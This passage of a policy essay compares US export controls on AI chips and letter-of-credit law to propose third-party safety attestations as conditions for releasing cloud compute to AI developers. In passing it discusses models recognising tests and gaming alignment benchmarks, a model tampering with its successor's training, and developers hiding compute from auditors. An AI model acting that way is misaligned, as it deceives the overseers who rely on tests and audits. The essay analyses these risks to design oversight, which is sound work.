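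A second provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if someone files reports on the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

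Export law also already makes chip manufacturers such as TSMC examine documents about their customers. A foundry or packaging company must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-center chip unless the chip's designer has official approval or the company can show otherwise. The company has fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer comes from a country subject to a licence requirement.

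The rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. Morrison Foerster notes that this also removed the export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That category meant export controls covered models as well as chips, but it controlled only where weights could go and did not address whether the model was safe.

All these provisions depend on suppliers knowing their customers. The bureau requires data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership. The rule's summary does not name a certificate that would satisfy this duty, or an outsider who could sign one. This has already caused trouble. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reports that an executive told the Financial Times there was no guidance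 on how to apply for a licence.

### The certificates for selling chips to China

The January rule is much more specific about the documents it requires. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse applications to sell advanced AI chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP (total processing performance) and below a limit on memory speed. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The change covers exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, and applicants get case-by-case review only if they supply a set of certifications.

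| What the applicant must certify or supply | Main source of the information | Outside test required |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's processing power, memory and connection speeds | The exporter | Yes, by an independent laboratory |
| Sufficient supply for American customers, and exports to China of no more than half the amount shipped in the United States | The exporter | No |
| No military, intelligence or weapons use, and no barred companies among the users | The exporter | No |
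| The customer's procedures for screening remote users | The customer | No |
| A list of remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran and five other places | The customer, or another party that knows them | No |
| For cloud operators, an undertaking not to pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission | The customer | No |
| Physical security where the chips will be | The exporter, describing the customer's site | No |

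The laboratory test works much like a documentary condition. An exporter may receive its licence on a promise to supply the certificate later, but it can't ship until the laboratory has confirmed the chips' specifications and the exporter has sent that confirmation to the bureau. Every shipment needs a review, but the laboratory may choose a representative sample to test.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export except its fee. The exporter still chooses the laboratory, so a laboratory that wants repeat business has some reason to be lenient. But the bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters using that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

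These are good terms for an independent examiner, but they apply to the part of the sale that is easiest to check. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed in an afternoon, but the test won't show whether the customer in Shanghai will rent the chip to a military research institute. Nearly all the information about the customer comes from the customer, through the exporter. The government gets the equivalent of the Italian machine sale's inspection certificate for the chips, and something like the seller's invoice for everything else.

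The bureau does not have to accept these statements as a bank would. It plans to routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, though it is unclear how much it will check. The bureau expected about 100 additional applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That seems too low for a form that includes questions about global chip-making capacity.

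### Outside security consultants in the Gulf

Some individually negotiated deals go further by having an outsider examine the customer. At King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, a consultancy approved by the Commerce Department oversees security for the AI chips in the Shaheen III supercomputer. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) describes the security system there as derived directly from the export licence's conditions. It also describes a similar arrangement at G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that runs its chips in a controlled environment validated by the US government.

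The consultant's role is the closest existing one to an assessor's, because the consultant looks at how a customer runs its data center, while the laboratory only tests the product.

The account comes from an interested party. Alvarez & Marsal is the consultant at KAUST, and its team helped design G42's controlled environment while at another firm. Its paper recommends making such consultants a regular part of AI exports, which would create more work for companies like it. The paper discloses all this and tells readers to weigh its analysis accordingly.

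The consultancy first points out that Shaheen III is the fastest supercomputer in the Middle East, that the project met its deadlines, and that G42 has trained well-regarded models. This shows that strict security conditions need not ruin a project, but not that they kept unauthorised users out. The consultancy concedes that both projects had unusual advantages, including support from heads of state and years of planning, and that two successes are too few to show how an ordinary project would fare. It leaves open how to accredit consultants, control their conflicts of interest and decide who is liable when they are wrong.

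Under a 2024 scheme for approving trusted foreign data centers, the US government could also require a center to admit US officials for inspections, improve its physical and digital security, bar certain people and limit the computing power it supplied to countries of concern (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

### A seller that hears a warning

Banks and exporters both handle documents about transactions they cannot fully see, but the law requires them to respond to doubts in opposite ways. Under the autonomy principle, the Santiago bank had to disregard the buyer's phone call about the wrong motors and pay because the documents looked right, whereas an exporter who received a similar warning would have to stop and investigate.

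The difference comes from the word "knowledge", which in the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials may infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard of facts or its efforts to avoid learning them. The bureau publishes a list of "red flags", such as a buyer who is reluctant to say what the product is for. An exporter that notices a red flag must resolve the doubt before it ships. A December 2024 rule added eight more red flags for advanced chips and related products, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

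Suppose a server maker in Texas has sold 1,000 H200s to a cloud operator in Portugal. The operator has signed a statement that no Chinese company will use them. On the morning of shipment, one of the server maker's engineers hears from a colleague at the cloud operator that a subsidiary of a Shenzhen company has reserved all 1,000. The chips total about 15,800,000 TPP, well over the threshold.

The signed statement is in order, so a bank would pay on it. But the server maker probably commits an offence if it ships, and the statement may count against the company if it looks like an attempt to avoid learning the truth. For a large sale, the civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a wilful violation can lead to prison.

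If the engineer had heard the news a month after delivery, the server maker would be in a much better position, because Morrison Foerster points out that the test is what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. The cloud operator would then have to get a licence for the new use.

The licence requirement for the five named countries is stricter still, because it applies regardless of what the supplier knows about the end use. A supplier that sends controlled chips to a Malaysian company without a licence breaks the rule even if it believes the company will use them to forecast the weather.

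A compute seller therefore could not rely on autonomy to excuse a breach of export law. Even if a contract obliged it to deliver within five days of receiving a compliant attestation, whatever anyone said about the buyer, that clause would be no defence to an unlawful shipment. Any contract with a release condition would need an exception for export controls, and the seller would still need a compliance department to consider rumours about the buyer, which the clerk checking attestations would ignore.

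Lawmakers could still choose the bank's rule for the safety attestation alone. The argument for this is that a server maker has no expertise in whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If it risked prosecution for misjudging this, it might refuse any customer that had received bad press. But a cloud operator is much closer to the facts than a bank in Santiago is to a factory in Italy. Its staff may learn that the developer has switched off the safeguards the assessor certified, and a rule requiring them to open the next stage of access anyway would be hard to defend. One compromise would let the operator rely on a valid attestation but require it to report serious warnings to the public authority that wrote the condition, which could then suspend access.

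Recent events show how strongly suppliers and lenders react when the penalty is large and the duty is vague. After the November rule, Nvidia told Dell and Supermicro to hold server deliveries to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to the Financial Times report that AIAIAI.FYI summarises. The new licence requirement explains much of this. Banks also suspended $500 million of credit for a data-center project linked to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026). The licence requirement does not directly explain their decision, because they were not exporting anything, but a borrower that cannot get chips or keep its main tenant may not repay. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) also describes suppliers and capital markets pulling back from business related to China.

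Nvidia had already gone further than the law required. In early November it reportedly told foreign cloud operators that at least 51% of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). It imposed this condition on chip sales on its own initiative and at some cost to its business, which suggests that a dominant supplier can impose terms on its customers' customers when it wants to. Nvidia had a reason to act because Washington was already worried about its chips reaching China, but it faces no comparable pressure over the safety of its customers' models. Buyers also have a strong incentive to get around such terms. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports black-market prices of $2.8 million for a rack of B300 chips.

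### What the export papers leave out

Export documents cover destination, ownership and end use. A British developer with no Chinese shareholders could satisfy every ownership check in the November rule even if it had never tested whether its models can help design a pathogen and kept the weights on a poorly protected server. A Chinese developer with excellent safety practices would need a licence for the same quantity of chips, and the January rule does not require an applicant to submit that developer's test results.

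The bureau justifies the November rule partly by dangers that also worry safety researchers, including more effective weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The rule addresses these dangers by keeping computing power away from certain companies. The bureau assumes that the danger lies in who controls the model, and the rule has no provision for a friendly company whose model is dangerous because of poor testing, theft or a failure of control.

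A few requirements resemble safety requirements. The January rule covers physical security at the data center and restricts the transfer of model weights, and an assessor checking for protection against theft would look at both. But records of building security and approved recipients don't show how the model behaves.

The bureau could in principle add a safety attestation to the papers an exporter must supply. The January list already includes conditions unrelated to the customer's conduct, such as adequate chip supplies for American buyers. But the new condition would apply only to exports. The American developers that train many of the most capable models can rent chips in data centers in the United States, which requires no export licence and none of these certificates from the supplier.

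## What a safety attestation could say and who could sign it

A safety attestation would have to cover the testing and security that export documents leave out, and somebody would have to decide exactly what it states. Trade finance offers little help, since the ICC rules leave the contents of an inspection certificate to the buyer. The inspector in Italy had an easy job because anyone could switch on the packing machine and watch it for an hour. A few facts about an AI developer are nearly as easy to observe, but there are others that nobody can establish at present.

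### Five kinds of statement

| Statement | How an assessor could establish it | How firmly | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed security controls were in operation on certain dates | Inspect the systems and try to get past the controls | Well, for the systems inspected | Other systems, and later changes |
| The developer followed its written safety policy for a named release | Read the decision records and interview staff | Fairly well | Whether the policy was any good |
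| Named tests on a named model gave stated results | Rerun the tests, or a sample of them | Well | How the model behaves outside the tests |
| The developer used its compute as declared | Compare the declaration with the logs, and look for chips missing from them | Roughly, and only with good records | Whether the work was safe |
| The model is safe | No accepted method exists | Not at all | Nearly everything |

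Security controls are most like the packing machine. If a developer requires two employees to approve any copying of a model's weights, an assessor can ask one employee to try copying them alone and see whether the attempt fails. The main danger is that the assessor will examine the wrong part of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), describes a company that guards its public service well but leaves its stored weights and research records exposed. A certificate about the public service would be accurate, but a thief could still get in through the storage system. The proposal calls this an abstraction error, in which the auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from an accurate finding about one part of it.

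To check whether a developer followed its safety policy, an assessor has to reconstruct what people decided and when. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes a sample finding that a company followed its "release gate", the checks it must pass before launching a model. Records and interviews can support such a finding. But the developer writes the policy, and a developer that loosens its policy, as Anthropic did with a commitment earlier in 2026, can still get a clean certificate for following the new version.

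The public would most like to have the statement in the last row of the table. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science does not yet support talk of verifying and auditing. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could prove or disprove.

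Competent assessors who give an overall view of risk tend to qualify it heavily. In May 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

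A regulator can use findings like these, but a cloud operator's clerk with until Friday to decide whether to switch on 40,000 chips cannot tell whether "we agree, but the evidence is inadequate" counts as a pass.

### A usable clause and an unusable one

A release condition therefore has to ask for something narrower. Here is an invented clause that would work:

> The certificate must be signed by the Assessor named in Annex A and dated no more than 30 days before presentation. It must state that between 1 and 12 March 2027 the Assessor's staff inspected every system that the Developer disclosed as holding the weights of models M4 and M5, and found all 22 controls listed in Annex B in operation.

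And one that would not:

> A certificate from a reputable independent expert confirming that the Developer takes appropriate measures to ensure that its AI models are safe.

Under the long clause, a clerk with no technical training can check the certificate against the two annexes, and the assessor can find out in twelve days whether it is true. The short clause leaves unclear who counts as reputable, which measures are appropriate, and what the models should be safe for. The cloud operator could therefore accept a letter from almost anyone, or reject an excellent one if it had found a better-paying customer. A careful assessor would refuse to sign such a vague statement, so only careless assessors would do the work.

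The long clause includes the words "disclosed by the Developer" because an assessor can inspect only the systems it knows about, and a developer could keep a copy of the weights somewhere it did not mention. To that extent, the certificate relies on the developer's own account, much as a bill of lading relies on the shipper's description of a sealed container.

The long clause also gives no assurance that 22 controls are enough. Whoever wrote Annex B decided that months earlier, perhaps before anyone knew how the developer stored its weights. Most of the expertise in a documentary scheme would have to go into writing the annex, so the public authority in the applicant's role would need people who understand how thieves steal models. The Chilean exporter likewise had to know what a good packing machine does before it could tell an inspector what to check.

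### Counting compute

Compute use is a promising subject for an attestation because it can be measured. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a research group, that companies regularly report how they divide their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. This is meant to make "pacing" possible, which means deliberately delaying the arrival of more capable models. If a company promises to limit the share of its compute that it uses to make AI more capable, others need a way to check that it has kept to the limit.

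A week later Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a method:

1. The company logs every job its chips run. The log records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research it also records the code and datasets, and for work that runs a finished model, which model and how much text.

2. The company converts different chips into a common unit. AI software and human reviewers then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't, and the company estimates how much of its compute sat idle.

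3. The company publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks. In one illustration, 64% goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 7% is idle. The report also gives an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of about 30 projects that the company classed as unrelated to capabilities.

4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

Projects are sampled at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it uses. Suppose a company has disguised a capabilities project as safety work, and it uses 10% of the compute in that class. Thirty independent draws would have a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, chance of including it at least once. If it used 1% of the compute, the chance would be 26%. Someone would still have to recognize it as capabilities work despite its description, which the company would presumably write.

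Lifland says the auditor must check that the compute it can see matches the declared split, and that there is no other compute. The logs help only with the first check, because a company can rent extra chips under another name and still keep perfect logs for the rest. Dean and Larsen count outside compute among the attacks that worry them most, along with mislabelling capabilities work. Stored text is also incomplete, because companies agree not to keep what some customers send.

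Dean and Larsen, who designed the method, concede that its basic version is not robust enough for a company under strong pressure to cheat. They estimate that with further measures the error could be about 6% even then, though this figure does not come from a trial. If it means 6% of all compute, a developer with 100,000 chips could have 6,000 doing undeclared work, about eight times the number of H200s at which the November export rule starts to require a licence. A company that had promised to limit capabilities research to 20% might be devoting 26% to it.

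Even with that margin, an auditor would still catch a developer that had promised 20% and was using 60%. A cloud operator could also help, since it bills for every chip-hour and can give the auditor a total to check against the developer's logs, at least for its own machines. But the attestation would cover only how fast a company is trying to advance, and a developer could keep to its 20% while guarding its weights badly.

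### Test results and later behaviour

An assessor can establish with little doubt that a model passed a test, but predicting what the model will do next month is harder, even if nobody changes it.

Suppose an assessor asks a model 1,000 times, in various ways, to help with a cyberattack, and it refuses every time. The true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at the 95% confidence level). If users made ten million similar requests a day, the model might comply with 30,000 of them. The estimate also assumes that real users ask in the same ways as the assessor, but the people most determined to misuse a model will try things the assessor never thought of.

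Unlike a packing machine, a model can also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the main limits of testing a finished model just before release. Cotra adds that when a model scores well on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether it behaves as its developers intend, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game them.

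The system around the model can also change. A developer may give the same model a new tool, relax a filter or send some users to another version. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

These limits affect good results much more than bad ones. If a model writes working attack code for an assessor, the assessor knows it can, but a failure shows only that one team did not get the code out of it in the time available. *Frontier AI Auditing* suitably limits its lowest-level sample conclusion to "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", within three weeks and using ordinary access. A release condition would usually rest on a negative result like this. The certificate should at least give the model version, the settings, the number of attempts and the date, and the authority writing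 the condition should make the certificate valid for only a short period.

### A model that does not exist yet

A bill of lading describes machines that are already on the ship. A developer renting 100,000 chips for a training run has nothing comparable to show when the cloud operator opens access, because the chips will not produce a model for an assessor to test until perhaps six months later.

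The attestation can cover the developer and its earlier models, but not the model it has yet to train, just as an inspector could have toured the Italian factory and tried last year's machines, but not the 20 on order. Such an attestation is still useful for judging security and management, which change slowly. A company that stored its last model's weights properly will probably do the same with the next. But it is a poor guide to what the next model will be able to do, particularly because developers usually train each generation with far more compute.

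METR has tried assessing companies instead of single models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including the raw reasoning the models write as they work. Such a report describes a company during a stated period, and an assessor could repeat the assessment before each large purchase of compute.

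The developer could also make promises about the new model, for example to pause training if a test halfway through shows that the model can help design a pathogen. An assessor could confirm that the developer had made the promise and had the staff and equipment to run the test, but could not certify that the developer would pause.

Staged access reduces the problem. The cloud operator might open 60,000 chips after receiving an attestation about the developer, and hold back the other 40,000 until an assessor had tested a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Outside testers already have some experience with unfinished models. OpenAI has supplied early checkpoints for independent tests since GPT-4, although those tests took place before a model was released, not before more compute was supplied. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar schedule for audits in general: yearly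 or half-yearly reviews of management and security, extra reviews at events such as a new training run, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes daily.

Early conditions do have an advantage over pre-release tests, because a check tied to the delivery of compute can happen before a company starts using the model internally. Apollo points out that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before the public sees the model. For example, a model might tamper with the training of its successor.

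When a developer rents chips to serve a finished model to customers, most of the timing problem disappears because the model already exists and the assessor can test it.

### Four levels of assurance

A certificate should also make clear how hard the assessor looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for this purpose.

| Level | Length and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
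|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mostly ordinary use of the model, with a few internal documents | Glaring gaps, and dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records, deeper access to models, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results | Systems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
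| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring, or collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and signed records from the hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

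In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best that existing practice had achieved and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The costs are loose estimates.

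Even so, money is unlikely to be the obstacle. At the earlier hypothetical price of $6 million a day for 100,000 chips, an AAL-2 audit costs as much as four hours' rent. Time is a much bigger problem. An audit that takes three months must start before the developer places its order, so the assessor would have to work at the company more or less permanently and issue certificates as orders came up.

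A bigger difficulty is that the two levels within reach, AAL-1 and AAL-2, assume a basically honest company. An AAL-1 assessor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. An AAL-2 assessor checks much more, but still assumes that the sample is representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Audits at these levels would expose a developer that had become careless. But a release condition gives a developer a new reason to deceive, since one bad certificate could delay its next model by months, and protection against deception starts only at AAL-3. At that level, Brundage and colleagues also insist that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit.

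### Who could sign in late 2026

Outsiders gained much better access to leading developers in autumn 2026. In the September essay at issue in the *Buist* lawsuit, Dario Amodei also promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made the same pledge (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also agreed to work with external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

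| Assessor | What it does and sees | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six staff assess risks, incidents and practices, using company laptops, offices and internal tools | Its own reports; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but has no veto |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Embedded staff test models and their safeguards | No agreed standard for reporting in September 2026 |
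| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six staff spend four months looking for signs that models subvert control | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
| METR, at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in one very large training run, using its checkpoints and monitoring records | Its findings, with possible redactions and delays |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Staff spend six weeks reviewing selected internal alignment tests and a handful of models | Its own report, but nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
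| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Studies the internal workings of models during training | Findings as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the arrangement, quotes Anthropic as encouraging its employees to share information with the six METR staff as they would with colleagues. Permitted redactions include customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may publicly comment on whether a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

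METR had less protection in its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published three weeks after the announcement. The terms of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping rival developers. That is a serious loss for a public report. But a certificate contains only the conclusion, so a release condition could work under such terms if the authority behind the condition could read the full report.

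Some critics think METR is too close to the companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. METR's critical review in May is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The objection that Anthropic can withdraw access is harder to answer. An assessor whose refusal to sign would cost Anthropic $6 million a day would be in a very different position from one that writes reports. Only a contract or a law that Anthropic could not change by itself would protect that assessor.

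OpenAI's terms are tighter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, also rejects the comparison with an employee's access. OpenAI must approve the lab's embedded staff and any further access they request. An OpenAI board committee receives the unredacted findings, while the public will learn only about released models. This limit on public disclosure would be awkward for a release condition, because a company's unreleased models are usually the best evidence of what its next training run will produce.

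Apollo accepted an unusual condition on its interviews with OpenAI employees. According to its announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the pilot. Readers of a report can take that explanation into account, but a certificate with 22 boxes has little room for one. An assessor under these terms should therefore leave a box unticked when its only support is an interview the assessor cannot use.

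Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Anthropic's published criteria say evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that Accenture is the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. Accenture is big enough to survive losing the contract, but Anthropic is both its customer and its supplier, which gives it a reason to keep Anthropic happy. Auditors in other industries have reported falsely for the firms that paid them.

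Goodfire would also be a doubtful signatory, because an assessor should not certify a safeguard it helped design. Its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a survey response to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI reported that it had worked with both bodies, under their earlier names, as well as with METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. The outside assessors received early checkpoints of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for release. A government tester does not need the developer's fee and may know secrets about weapons that private assessors don't, but it may not have the capacity to sign certificates for every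 large compute purchase. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, an April 2026 issue of the newsletter Transformer, was critical of official testing.

Governments could instead decide which private assessors may sign. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accountants of listed American companies. It would be able to revoke an assessor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The Commerce Department already has a similar power over the laboratories that test chips bound for China. Without such a body, the cloud operator and the developer would have to agree on whom to name in Annex A.

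## Checking the attestation: exact wording, discrepancies and waivers

After the assessor signs the certificate, the developer gives it to the cloud operator, and someone has to decide whether it is acceptable. Banks have long made similar decisions about trade documents under letters of credit. Their checks are strict and most sets of documents fail at first, but the sellers usually get paid anyway.

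### Five days and one notice

Article 14 of the ICC rules requires the bank to decide, from the documents alone, whether they appear "on their face" to comply with the credit, the rules and standard banking practice. If the serial numbers on the Italian inspection certificate differ from those on the invoice, the clerk in Milan treats the difference as a discrepancy and does not ask the factory which is right.

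Under Article 16, a bank that refuses must send a single notice by the close of the fifth banking day after presentation. In it, the bank must state that it is refusing, list every discrepancy it relies on, and say what it is doing with the papers. A bank that breaks these rules can no longer object, so it has to pay. Requiring a single notice gives the seller a fair chance to correct its mistakes, because the bank can't raise a new objection each time the seller fixes the last one.

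The seller still needs enough time to correct discrepancies. The Italian manufacturer's 21 days ran out on 10 June. If the clerk had found a mistake on 12 June, the manufacturer could no longer have fixed it and would have needed a waiver from the Chilean buyer to get paid.

The issuing bank may ask the buyer for a waiver, but it doesn't have to, and asking does not extend the five days. HandyBulk's *Bills of Lading and Banks’ Duties Under Documentary Credits*, a shipping website's guide to the case law, explains that English courts let the bank consult the buyer about faults it has already found, but not hand over the documents so that the buyer can look for more. If prices have fallen since the sale, the buyer may want an excuse to back out.

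### Conditions that name no document

Under Article 14, banks must also disregard a condition if the credit names no document to show compliance. If the Chilean buyer had written "machines must meet Chilean hygiene law" without asking for a certificate, the Milan bank would have ignored the condition.

Otherwise, the bank would have to investigate. In *Banque de l'Indochine v Rayner*, as described by HandyBulk, the credit required a ship whose owner belonged to an international shipping conference, a kind of trade association. The Court of Appeal criticised the condition because it made the bank establish a fact about the outside world. Requiring a certificate of membership would have avoided the problem.

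If a compute contract copied this rule, many safety promises would have no effect as release conditions. For example, "The Developer shall maintain effective safeguards against theft" names no document, so a developer with no safeguards would still get its chips, though the promise might support a lawsuit later.

Naming a document without specifying its contents is nearly as bad. According to the ICC Academy, the ICC's training arm, banks will accept most kinds of document even if the credit does not state who must issue them or what they must contain. In *The Commercial Banking Co. of Sydney Ltd. v. Jalsard Pty. Ltd* (1972), the credit required only a "certificate of inspection". Surveyors supplied one and the bank accepted it, but the goods turned out to have defects that a visual inspection could not reveal. The Privy Council held that the bank was not liable.

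### One expert instead of two

The best-known case on exact wording, the House of Lords' *Equitable Trust Company of New York v. Dawson Partners, Ltd* (1927), concerned a third party's certificate of quality. In the 1920s, Dawson Partners agreed to buy vanilla beans from a seller in Batavia, now Jakarta. According to the case's headnote, their credit required a Dutch government certificate of quality, issued by "experts who are sworn brokers" and signed by the Chamber of Commerce.

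The instructions went to Batavia by coded cable, and the code word could mean one expert or several. The bank there took it to mean one. The seller collected the money by presenting a certificate from a single expert, who had failed to notice that the shipment was mostly rubbish.

Equitable Trust, the issuing bank, then sued the buyers for reimbursement. It won at trial but lost in the Court of Appeal (*Equitable Trust Company of New York v. Dawson Partners, Ltd*, 1926) and again in the House of Lords. The bank had paid on the word of one expert, although the buyers had asked for experts, in the plural. Viscount Sumner wrote that there was "no room for documents which are almost the same". A bank acts at its own risk only when it departs from its instructions.

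The bank was liable even though a second expert might have missed the fraud too. The buyers had required two experts for their protection, perhaps because a dishonest seller would find it harder to fool or bribe both, and a branch that knew little about the sale was not entitled to decide that one was enough.

Banks check certificates carefully because they can lose money if they don't. A bank that pays on a certificate that doesn't match the letter of credit loses its right to reimbursement, so it automatically bears the loss. A cloud operator earns rent as soon as it releases the chips, so it would need to face a large enough penalty for accepting a wrong attestation to make it check as closely as a bank does.

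### How exact is exact?

Lawyers call the rule behind *Dawson* "strict compliance", although the phrase isn't in the ICC rules. The ICC Banking Commission's *Reducing discrepancy rates under Documentary Credits* (2022) calls the belief that documents must strictly comply a widespread misunderstanding. The Commission's *ISBP 821 Review* (2024) recommends telling examiners to consider a document's structure and purpose when they read it.

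English judges still use the phrase, but they allow for obvious slips and expect the reader to use some intelligence. In *Fortis Bank S.A /N.V & Anor v Indian Overseas Bank* (2009), a High Court case about shipments of scrap metal, the bank objected to bills of lading that gave a company's name in the space for describing packages and goods. The judge dismissed the objection because the text plainly identified the company as a party to notify.

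The same judge upheld another objection, this one to a certificate whose wording the credit had dictated. The certificate had to say that documents would travel by courier "at our cost", meaning the seller's, but the seller had changed this to the issuing bank's cost. The seller's side argued that the bank had not been charged and never would be. But checking that would have required an inquiry into facts, and the certificate lacked the required words.

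A bank that acts on a reasonable reading of ambiguous instructions can still claim reimbursement, even if a court later prefers a different reading. This rule did not protect the bank in *Dawson*, because the ambiguity was in the cable, not in the buyers' instructions. If a public authority wrote an unclear release condition, an operator could reasonably claim the same protection, and the public would bear the risk of the bad drafting.

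### Most papers fail, and the buyer pays anyway

For *The Role of Letters of Credit in Payment Transactions* (2000), the law professor Ronald Mann visited five US banks in the summer of 1999 and examined 100 transactions at each, half imports and half exports. Only 27% of the 500 presentations conformed to the credit. The buyer waived the discrepancies and paid in full in all but one of the other 365 or so.

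Mann relied on the banks' own records of discrepancies, which may overstate the number of real faults. Gillette (2000), in *Letters of Credit as Signals*, points out that a bank has good reason to call a doubtful document discrepant. The customer can easily waive the discrepancy, but if the bank accepts the document, it may have to answer to a customer who regrets the payment.

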